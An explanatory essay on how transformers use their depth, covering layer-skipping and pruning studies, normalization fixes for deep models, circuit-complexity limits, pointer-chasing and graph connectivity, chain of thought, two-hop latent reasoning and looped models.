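Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what later layers did, while skipping one in the second half hardly changed it, although both affected the prediction of the next token about equally. Skipping a second-half layer only on earlier tokens had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. So the late layers mainly adjust the current prediction, and don't seem to compute intermediate results that the model uses again.

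Near the middle of the network, the size of each layer's addition relative to the hidden state also dropped sharply. The layers there went from mostly cancelling what was already in the hidden state to mostly strengthening it.

Csordás and colleagues then asked whether a deeper model does anything that a shallower one doesn't. They trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from those of the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with one map for each pair of layers. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, such as the middle layers of both models. The large model therefore seems to stretch the same computation over more layers, since its last layers should have had no good match if it had added new steps at the end.

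*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports that late layers are also weak in models trained on protein sequences, and more so in larger models. In a model with 15 billion parameters, skipping many of the layers in the second half had little effect on the layers after them.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

Csordás and colleagues found no sign that a model uses its late layers more for harder problems. They tested competition mathematics problems of graded difficulty and questions that chain several facts together. For each level, they took 20 examples and computed the average position of the layers that influenced later tokens. This average did not change as the problems got harder.

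*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended the test to more models. The table gives the layer, counting from zero, where the switch from cancelling to strengthening happens. The first number is for a base model and the second is for a version that DeepSeek trained to write long chains of reasoning.

| Qwen 2.5 model | Layers | Choosing a sentence ending | School mathematics | Contest mathematics |
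|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 16 / 17 | 16 / 16 | 16 / 17 |
| 7B | 28 | 16 / 16 | 11 / 16 | 16 / 16 |
| 14B | 48 | 27 / 26 | 30 / 30 | 30 / 30 |
| 32B | 64 | 43 / 42 | 46 / 42 | 46 / 46 |

With one exception, the switch comes between 56% and 73% of the way through the network. The reasoning models don't use more of their layers, so Hu and colleagues attribute the models' better results to longer written reasoning. In the two larger models, the switch comes three or four layers later on contest problems than on sentence endings, but Hu and colleagues treat this as no real change. They also warn that some of their measures are unstable. One puts the switch for the smallest reasoning model at layer 1 on school mathematics but at layers 20 and 24 on the other two tasks.

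These tests average over many tokens, and many tokens in an answer to a hard problem are easy to predict. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, April 2026) uses a task where the answer is a single word. The model reads a short story about a family and has to say how two of its members are related. For example, given that John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, it has to say how Elizabeth is related to Michael. A chain of 2 to 10 relationships connects the two people, and longer chains make the problem harder.

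One way to see when the answer forms is to apply the model's output step directly to the hidden state after each layer, skipping the remaining layers. In some of the larger models tested this way, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the right answer started to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they were also poor at the task.

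Curth and colleagues also changed one relation in a story and copied hidden states from the original run into the altered one. If copying a state restores the original answer, that state still carries the information about the relation. In longer stories, the information generally moved to later words at earlier layers, so the models used more layers to combine it. The effects are modest, and this part of the study used at most 30 stories per setting.

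The effect became clearer after Curth and colleagues trained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. Answers to longer stories then formed in later layers, especially in larger models. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on chains of 11 to 15 links, which were longer than any in training. Curth and colleagues suggest that the models had no spare layers left. Models trained with small changes to only their attention weights kept their language ability and handled the longer chains, but the layer at which their answers appeared did not depend on chain length.

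So transformers can learn to use more layers on harder problems, but general training on text teaches them to do so only weakly. Csordás and colleagues also found evidence for this when they trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems. These models used more layers for later steps, and the effect was stronger when they were not trained to predict the wording of the questions, which is mostly guesswork.

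### Why late layers do little, and some repairs

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, found that nearly half the layers in popular models, including Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen, are less effective than expected. They attribute this to pre-layer normalization (Pre-LN), which most transformers use. Pre-LN rescales the hidden state to a standard size before each step but adds the step's result to the original, unscaled hidden state. The hidden state is therefore a running sum that keeps growing, while the additions stay about the same size.

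Suppose every layer adds an unrelated vector of the same length. The fifth layer's vector is then half as long as the sum of the previous four, and the 65th layer's is an eighth as long as the sum of the previous 64. In Sun and colleagues' analysis, the spread of the values grows exponentially with depth. A deep layer then passes on its input almost unchanged and contributes little to training.

Their fix, LayerNorm Scaling, divides the rescaled input of layer l by √l, which slows the growth. In models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters, it consistently led to better predictions than earlier normalization methods. But this improvement need not come from better use of the late layers. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025), LayerNorm Scaling did not improve the use of depth on any of three measures, and it moved computation towards the early layers. One reason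 may be that dividing a late layer's input also shrinks what the layer adds. Models that started shallow and gained layers during training did use their later layers more on most measures.

Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, replaced the running sum with a Highway-style connection, which blends a layer's input and output instead of adding them. Their transformer, KEEL, trained reliably with more than 1,000 layers and beat Pre-LN at every depth from 64 to 1,024 layers.

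In October 2026, *LayerRoPE* (2026) compared several methods at depths of up to 512 layers, with the best learning rate for each:

| Method | What happened as layers were added |
|---|---|
| Normalizing after each step (Post-Norm) | training diverged from 192 layers |
| LayerNorm Scaling | worse beyond 96 layers |
| Pre-LN | no improvement after 256 layers, worse at 512 |
| DeepNet, a design for very deep transformers | better at every depth |
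| LayerRoPE | better than all the others at every depth |

The depth at which extra layers stop helping depends heavily on how the layers are joined, so it is not a limit on depth itself. This matters for a dispute about how wide and deep large models should be. *Inverse Depth Scaling* implies that width and depth should grow roughly in proportion. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) argues that width should grow 2.8 times faster than depth, and that if its trend holds beyond 7 billion parameters, models such as GPT-3 and LLaMA may be 3.6 to 4.9 times deeper than the point where more layers start to hurt performance.

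Some repairs are now used in large models. The team behind the Kimi models replaced the plain sum of layer outputs with Attention Residuals, which give each layer its own weights for the outputs of earlier layers. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that this addresses the problem of each layer's share shrinking as the sum grows. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a model with 80 billion parameters, uses a version that groups transformer layers in fours to save computing resources.

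Mixture-of-experts models, which run only a few of their many subnetworks on each token, also seem to make better use of their depth. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) scored the usefulness of the layers at 0.81 in an ordinary model and 0.94 in a mixture-of-experts model that ran the same number of parameters per token.

### Copying a deep network into a shallow one

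If a deep network doesn't use its depth, a shallow one should be able to do the same job. Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, tested this by training shallow networks to copy deep ones. The shallow networks learned to predict the raw scores that the deep networks gave to every possible answer. These scores contain more information than the correct answers alone, such as which wrong answers scored highly.

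On TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech, the task was to identify the speech sounds:

| Network | Parameters | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, trained on the correct answers | 12 million | 23.1% |
| Three hidden layers, trained on the correct answers | 12 million | 21.9% |
| One hidden layer, trained as a copy | 12 million | 21.6% |
| One hidden layer, trained as a copy | 180 million | 20.0% |
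| Convolutional network | 13 million | 19.5% |
| Nine convolutional networks together (the original) | 125 million | 18.5% |

The shallow network with 12 million parameters could therefore represent a better function than the one it learned when trained on the correct answers. Ba and Caruana concluded that depth may make learning easier without always being essential.

The results on the CIFAR-10 photographs were weaker. The shallow copy needed a convolutional layer, had about 70 million parameters, and got 14.2% of the images wrong, compared with 11.0% for the four convolutional networks it was trained to copy.

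Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016), in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a stronger original, 16 deep networks that together reached 93.8% accuracy. They also searched extensively for the best training settings for each copy:

| Copy | 1 million parameters | 10 million | 31.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer, no convolution | 65.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
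| 5 hidden layers, no convolution | 66.4% | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| 1 convolutional layer | 84.5% | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| 2 convolutional layers | 87.9% | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| 4 convolutional layers | 91.3% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

Among networks trained to copy deeper ones, a network with two convolutional layers and one million parameters beat one with a single convolutional layer and 31.6 million parameters. Without convolution, extra layers hardly helped. Urban and colleagues could not rule out that better training would have found a good shallow copy, but their search for one makes that less likely.

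Four convolutional layers were enough for the copies, so the experiment shows that some depth is necessary, but not that more is always better. Later results for residual networks are similar. In *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016), a network with 14 layers, ten parallel functions in each block and 1.7 million parameters got 6.42% of CIFAR-10 images wrong. Two 110-layer networks with the same number of parameters got 6.61% and 6.37% wrong. With only eight layers, the error rose to 7.37%. *On residual network depth* (2025) describes wide residual networks that outperformed much deeper, thinner ones and took less computation to train.

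### Where the layers matter

Removing layers from a language model also shows which tasks need them. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) found that removing up to half the layers had little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Removing any layers lowered the score on school mathematics and on choosing sentence endings. To test whether deep layers matter only for long answers, they also had the model write out its reasoning on MMLU. Removing layers had about as little effect as before, which suggests that the deep layers matter more for reasoning than for producing long answers.

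Which layers look dispensable also depends on how one chooses them. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) reports that choosing layers to remove by how well the remaining model predicts text gives a different set from choosing them by how well it picks correct answers. The shortened models that predicted text best were not reliably the best at reasoning. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026), which includes Qwen3.8-27B among its models, finds that the best choice changes again if a linear map compensates for the missing layers.

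Outside language, *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) reports that much deeper networks enabled simulated agents to reach goals in new ways. The agents learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), without rewards or demonstrations, to judge which actions lead towards which states. The networks needed residual connections, normalization and a smooth activation function to train at that depth. The gain does not show that the layers compose a thousand steps. Better agents also explore more of their surroundings and so collect better examples, which might account for part of the gain.

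The clearest evidence that language models need depth comes from a controlled experiment by Ye and colleagues (2024). In *Physics of Language Models*, they trained transformers from scratch on synthetic school mathematics problems, with 4, 8, 12, 16 or 20 layers and two sizes at each depth. The four-layer models did worse even when each hidden state had 1,920 numbers, so width did not make up for the missing layers. Earlier work had found that only total size mattered for storing and retrieving facts, even with two layers.

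Ye and colleagues attribute the need for depth to planning. Suppose a problem asks how many pencils a school has. Before writing the first line of a solution, the model has to work backwards from the question to find which quantities it needs. The total depends on the number of classrooms and the pencils in each, and those depend on other quantities, while the rest of the problem may be irrelevant. The longer this chain of dependencies, the more layers the model needs to follow it.

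This also helps reconcile the experiment with the measurements on large models. Mathematical reasoning makes up a tiny share of language models' training text, so a benefit of depth for reasoning could barely show in the average loss that Liu and colleagues analysed. The models in the experiment also had to plan without writing out the steps. When Ye and colleagues wrote the backward reasoning into the training solutions, the model needed fewer layers.

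## How much depth does a chain of reasoning need?

A network runs its layers in order, so steps that must happen in sequence need depth. Reasoning seems to be the clearest case, because each step needs the result of the one before. But it is hard to determine how many layers a chain of steps needs, because some chains get much shorter when many steps can run in parallel, and a model that writes its steps down can start again from its first layer each time. The best-known estimate of the depth needed comes from timing the brain.

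### Ten steps in a tenth of a second

Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard argued in 1982 that the brain has no time for long sequences of operations. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues gave the arithmetic in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (1987). People can name a picture in about half a second. A neuron's basic operation takes a few milliseconds, so only about a hundred operations can follow one another in that time, while the best AI programs of the day needed millions. They called this limit the hundred-step rule.

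Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the same reasoning to artificial networks. In a pre-pandemic interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, he recalled the idea from about 2010. A person can recognise any object in 100 milliseconds. In that time a neuron fires perhaps ten times, which is "kind of like 10 layers", so a large ten-layer network should be able to do it too. *The Future of AI* (2024), a blog post about one of his later talks, states more generally that ten layers could do anything a person can do in a fraction of a second. It bases this on the premises that real neurons are slow and that artificial neurons resemble them.

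The first premise holds up, though ten is only approximate. The number of steps depends on how fast a signal passes from one neuron to the next, not on how often a single neuron fires. Feldman's figures imply about 5 milliseconds per step, or twenty steps in a tenth of a second. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* reports that feedback from one visual area can act on the area below it within 10 milliseconds. Primates classify objects in under 150 milliseconds, according to *Recurrent processing improves occluded object recognition and gives rise to perceptual hysteresis*, so ten to thirty steps seems a fair estimate.

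The second premise is much weaker. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes a 2003 result by Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel that predicting the output of one pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex, takes a network with at least two layers. A neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs, do some of the computing themselves. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, review evidence that a single human dendrite can compute an exclusive-or, which an artificial network can't do without a hidden layer. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London needed five to eight layers to imitate a detailed model of one rat neuron. At that rate, ten firings in a row would correspond to 50 to 80 layers. But their network had to reproduce the timing of individual spikes, so it may have needed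 more depth than a neuron contributes to any particular task.

*The neuroscience of transformers* makes a related objection on a larger scale. Researchers often match a whole area of the cortex with one network layer, which ignores the area's several layers of cells and the loops between them.

Loops are everywhere in the visual system, but it can still be compared with a plain stack of layers because a signal needs time to go round a loop. Ten time steps of a looping network are the same computation as ten layers that share their weights. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino, 2025) compared fifteen networks with 218 people on pictures that were partly hidden, cluttered or scrambled, each shown for 50 milliseconds. Loops helped the networks match human accuracy, but no more than extra layers did. *Depth in convolutional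 neural networks solves scene segmentation* suggests that the brain uses loops to do what a very deep network does with layers.

The brain's size also limits the argument. Feldman and colleagues estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons and each retina has over a million output cells. A million points form about 500 billion pairs, so the brain doesn't have enough neurons to use one for every line between two points on the retina. A ten-step method that needs that many units isn't evidence of what people do.

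The timing argument shows that some highly parallel device can recognise an object in a few dozen steps at most, but not that one artificial layer can do the work of one of those steps, or that training can find the right weights. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, calls the inference extraordinarily dubious because it treats biological and artificial neurons as equivalent. The inference was still a good guess about object recognition. AlexNet, the 2012 network that Sutskever built with Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton, had eight layers and beat everything before it, although residual networks later kept improving up to 152 layers.

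The argument also covers only quick judgements. At ten milliseconds a step, a minute of thought has room for 6,000 steps in a row.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

A language model has a similar limit for each token it generates, since its number of layers is fixed. In the attention step, each token has a query, a list of numbers used to find relevant information, and every earlier token supplies a key and a value. The layer compares the query with all the keys, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and adds the weighted average of the values to the token's hidden state. If one key matches far better than the others, this amounts to looking up a single value. Since all the tokens go through a layer at the same time, a longer text gives the model more width but no more depth.

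In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that such a model is a threshold circuit of constant depth. They assume that the model's numbers have at most c·log₂ n binary digits on a text of n tokens, for some constant c. This assumption is mild, since 20 digits are enough to number a million tokens.

Most of what a layer does is to compute functions of a few such numbers. With c·log₂ n input bits, such a function has only n<sup>c</sup> possible inputs, so a circuit with one AND gate for each input stays small. For 1,024 tokens and 20 digits, that makes about a million ANDs, in three layers of gates including the NOTs. The only operation that involves all the tokens at once is the sum in the attention step, and threshold circuits can add n numbers in a fixed number of layers. Call that number a. A transformer with d layers then becomes a circuit with

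3 + (9 + 2a)·d

layers of gates. If a were 4, an 80-layer transformer would become a circuit with 1,363 layers, which is deep, but no deeper for a book than for a sentence.

The model therefore can't compute anything outside TC<sup>0</sup>. This rules out little for certain, because nobody has proved that TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than NC<sup>1</sup>. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a program using only order log n memory can print out the circuits. By the space hierarchy theorem, such circuits can't solve problems that need much more memory, such as deciding who wins any given position of the board game Hex on boards of every size. For more ordinary tasks, like evaluating a deeply nested logical formula, the limit depends on the unproved assumption that TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> differ.

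A task also doesn't need many layers just because people do it in many steps. People do long multiplication in sequence only because they can write one digit at a time. Threshold circuits can multiply two n-digit numbers, or sort n numbers, in a fixed number of layers, however large n is.

### Following links

A better test of serial reasoning is a chain of lookups. Suppose eight lockers each contain a note that names another locker:

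| Locker | 1 link | 2 links | 4 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | D | G | B |
| B | F | H | A |
| C | A | D | E |
| D | G | E | F |
| E | B | F | C |
| F | H | C | D |
| G | E | B | H |
| H | C | A | G |

The text gives only the locker that each note leads to, and the task is to start at locker A and follow seven notes. A transformer can do this with one lookup per layer. The first layer looks up the note in locker A and replaces the "A" stored at the question's token with "D". Each later layer follows the next note in the same way, so the token holds "C" after seven layers.

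The model can also get there in three layers. While the question's token makes its first lookup, every other token can make one too. Locker A's note points to D, so A's token looks up D's note and gets G, the locker two links from A. After one layer, the model has the two-link destination for every locker. Repeating the step with those destinations gives the four-link ones. The question's token uses each set of destinations as it becomes available, moving one link from A to D, two more to E and four more to C. Following k links this way takes about log₂ k layers, so a thousand links take ten layers instead of a thousand.

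This method needs fewer layers because it does much more work in each one. All the lockers update their entries, even though most of them have nothing to do with the answer. A transformer updates every token in each layer anyway. A bigger obstacle is that a token in an ordinary language model can read only earlier tokens, so locker A's token can't look up D's note if the note comes later in the text. Repeating the list once for every doubling would avoid this problem.

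When each locker contains several notes, the task becomes graph connectivity, which means deciding whether any route leads from one point (vertex) to another. Merrill and Sabharwal adapted the doubling trick to it in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025). If the model knows which pairs of vertices have a route of up to eight links between them, it can find the pairs with a route of up to sixteen by looking for a halfway point. One layer checks, for every pair and every possible halfway point, whether both halves exist. The next layer checks whether any halfway point worked. With n vertices the construction takes 18 + 2·log₂ n layers, rounding the logarithm up, and it uses some attention that looks both ways. A transformer with d layers can therefore handle any graph with up to 2<sup>(d−20)/2</sup> vertices:

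| Layers | Vertices | Combinations of a pair and a halfway point |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64 | 262,144 |
| 40 | 1,024 | 1.1 billion |
| 80 | 1.1 billion | 10<sup>27</sup> |

The model needs tokens to hold all the combinations in the last column, so with this method it would run out of room for text long before it ran out of layers.

In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), Clayton Sanford and colleagues reached similar conclusions by comparing a transformer with a group of computers that each store a small part of the problem and exchange messages in rounds. One round corresponds to a fixed number of layers. Every known method for deciding whether a sparse graph with n vertices is connected takes order log n rounds, and researchers conjecture that no faster method exists.

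So the upper limits on depth are theorems, and the lower limits all depend on something unproved:

| Claim about graph connectivity | Status |
|---|---|
| Of order log n layers are enough | proved |
| No fixed number of layers is enough at polynomial size | true unless TC<sup>0</sup> contains NL, a class in which connectivity is among the hardest problems |
| Fewer than order log n layers are not enough, if the layers are not too wide | true if the conjecture about message rounds is |

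Training may not find the doubling method. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites one study in which leading language models solved graph connectivity almost perfectly on small graphs, and another in which transformers had more trouble learning it as the graphs grew.

### Writing the steps down

A model that writes a chain of thought can compute more steps in sequence than one pass through its layers allows. It runs all its layers to produce each token, then uses that token as input for the next. An 80-layer model that writes 100 tokens therefore applies up to 8,000 layers in sequence.

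When a model writes an intermediate result as a token, the next pass can use that result from the first layer. Attention alone can't do this. If a result first appears in layer 60, later tokens can read it through attention only from layer 61 onward. But a written token can hold much less information than a hidden state. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while a hidden state consists of thousands of numbers.

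For the lockers, the model can write "D, G, E, B, F, H, C". Each token takes one lookup, so a few layers are enough however long the chain is. The model can compute the parity of 1,024 bits in the same way, by writing the running parity after each bit. It can work through any Boolean circuit one gate at a time, looking up each gate's two inputs among the tokens it has already written and then writing the output. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can carry out a circuit of T gates by writing on the order of T tokens. A model with a fixed number of layers can therefore do anything a computer can do in polynomial time, as long as it may write polynomially many tokens.

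Guhao Feng and colleagues proved in 2023 that a transformer of constant size can evaluate arithmetic expressions, with every result reduced to its remainder after division by 7, if it writes out the intermediate steps. For example, it can rewrite 2 + 3 × (1 + 4) as 2 + 3 × 5, then 2 + 1, then 3. It can also solve systems of linear equations this way. To give the answer without these steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers would need more than polynomial size, unless TC<sup>0</sup> equals NC<sup>1</sup>.

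These theorems are about what a model can represent. Written steps probably help training as well, since they provide the kind of intermediate labels that networks need to learn parities. Layers still matter when a model writes out its reasoning. A November 2026 instalment of *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model that does two reasoning steps per written step can in principle reason twice as deeply as one that does a single step, over a chain of the same length.

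### Two steps without writing

Researchers usually test how many steps models take before they write anything with a two-hop question, such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Counted as in the locker example, this takes two lookups, so a model with dozens of layers should have enough depth.

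However, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews studies in which models often got two-hop questions wrong even though they answered each half correctly when asked separately. Researchers looked inside the models and found that the early layers often retrieve the connecting fact (here, 86), but the later layers then fail to use it.

A model can also give the right answer without combining the facts that lead to it. For example, it might say that the United States hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born merely because she is American. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes an experiment that used invented facts to rule out such shortcuts. Models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o were taught these facts. They could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew.

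One possible reason is the order of the layers. Each layer has its own weights, which store facts the model learned in training. If the first hop finishes in layer 20 and the second fact is stored in layer 10, the signal has already passed the layer it needs. The model would then need a second copy of the fact in a later layer, which is more likely if the fact appeared often in training. This explanation fits the results but assumes that the hops happen in the order of the layers, which *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions.

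The *Physics of Language Models* experiment avoids the problem of stored facts by putting everything in the prompt. Three sentences each give one person's birth year. Three more each say that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three, and the question asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy. Even among models with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, only the ordinary transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, which is what a model would score if it worked out the answer a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of this advantage.

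Larger models do better. Ryan Greenblatt's post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports scores on facts that the models already knew, with no written steps allowed:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

If each hop succeeded independently at the same rate, 60% accuracy on two hops would imply 77% per hop and 46% on three. The actual figure is 34%. Opus 4 fell proportionally further short, scoring 7% against an expected 17%. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but a third hop seems harder for these models than a second. Opus 4 also beat its successor, Opus 4.5, so newer models aren't always better.

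Even strong models from 2025 could regularly manage only two or three dependent recalls in one pass, although they had far more layers than that. The way training arranges the facts and lookups across the layers limits them. The number of layers becomes the limit only for much longer chains.

### Running the same layers again

A model can also get more steps by running some of its layers repeatedly before writing a token. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a model of this kind with 3.5 billion parameters, trained on 800 billion tokens. Huginn runs the hidden state through the same block of layers as many times as the user chooses, and each pass gives the next the whole hidden state instead of a single token. More passes improved its scores on reasoning tests, sometimes greatly, up to the amount of computation a model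 with 50 billion parameters would use.

Looping suits the problems above well. The transformer for graph connectivity alternates between the same two kinds of layer, so it could loop through one pair of layers, with more passes for bigger graphs. If a model needs a fact that is stored in an earlier layer, looping also gives it another chance to retrieve that fact.

It is less clear that trained loops do anything like this. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found little evidence of intermediate results inside Huginn when it did arithmetic without writing steps. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, extra passes didn't make up for the lack of written steps. Huginn scored 24.87% and 38.13% on the paper's two measures with written steps, and far lower without them.

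Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, offer a possible reason. In many of the looped models they studied, the hidden state settles into a cycle, in which each layer of the block produces nearly the same result on every pass. Each pass also goes through much the same stages as an ordinary network does from bottom to top. Once the state has settled, further passes repeat the last one instead of adding steps to a chain of reasoning.

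A settled state is useful for some puzzles because it can represent a finished solution. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) lists several recent designs built on this idea, including one that stops looping when the state stops changing. Other small looped models, such as the Tiny Reasoning Model, repeatedly revise a draft answer along with a hidden state. *Solve the Loop* (2026) notes that such models have done well on hard reasoning tasks with little training data.

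A block also has to be trained for looping. *Thinking in Depth, Speaking Directly* (2026) describes a speech model trained to go through a block four times. When the researchers kept the number of passes fixed but used ordinary blocks, not trained for looping, in some of them, the model did little better than if it had skipped those passes. Replacing more of the ordinary blocks with trained ones improved it steadily. A version trained with six passes reasoned less accurately than the one with four, partly because it stopped following the required answer format.

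Each pass through a looped model takes time and, in standard implementations, additional memory. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that these implementations store separate attention data for every layer in every pass, so a block of four layers that runs 32 times needs as much of this memory as an ordinary 128-layer model. *Solve the Loop* cites a report that training a looped model can take as much computation as training an ordinary one ten times its size. But developers are still building looped models, such as the foundation model *Intern-S2-Mobius* (2026), which stores its knowledge in a shared memory that separate components repeatedly read as they refine hidden states before producing several tokens at once.

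### Is a hidden state a thought?

Sutskever no longer uses the ten-layer argument for thinking in general. In a 2024 talk, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI reasoning*, he called what the brain does in a tenth of a second intuition and distinguished it from reasoning, which makes a system less predictable. By that usage, a single pass through a transformer is intuition, and reasoning starts when the model writes. But the distinction isn't that clear, since Gemini 3 Pro answers a third of three-hop questions correctly without writing anything first.

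If a chain of thought is a series of states in which each one depends on the last, researchers can test for it by changing an intermediate result inside the model and seeing whether the answer changes to match. Curth and colleagues did something close to this with their family stories, by copying hidden states from one version of a story into another. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* leaves such a test of Huginn to future work. A hidden state that contains "86" would fail the test if the higher layers ignored it, even though a researcher could read the right number off it. Written steps can also fail, if the model would have given the same answer whatever it had written.

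Passing the test would show only that the model's steps depend on one another. There is no consensus on what else a process needs to count as thinking. Theorems about depth can't settle that question, because they apply equally to a person following notes from locker to locker and to a pocket calculator.
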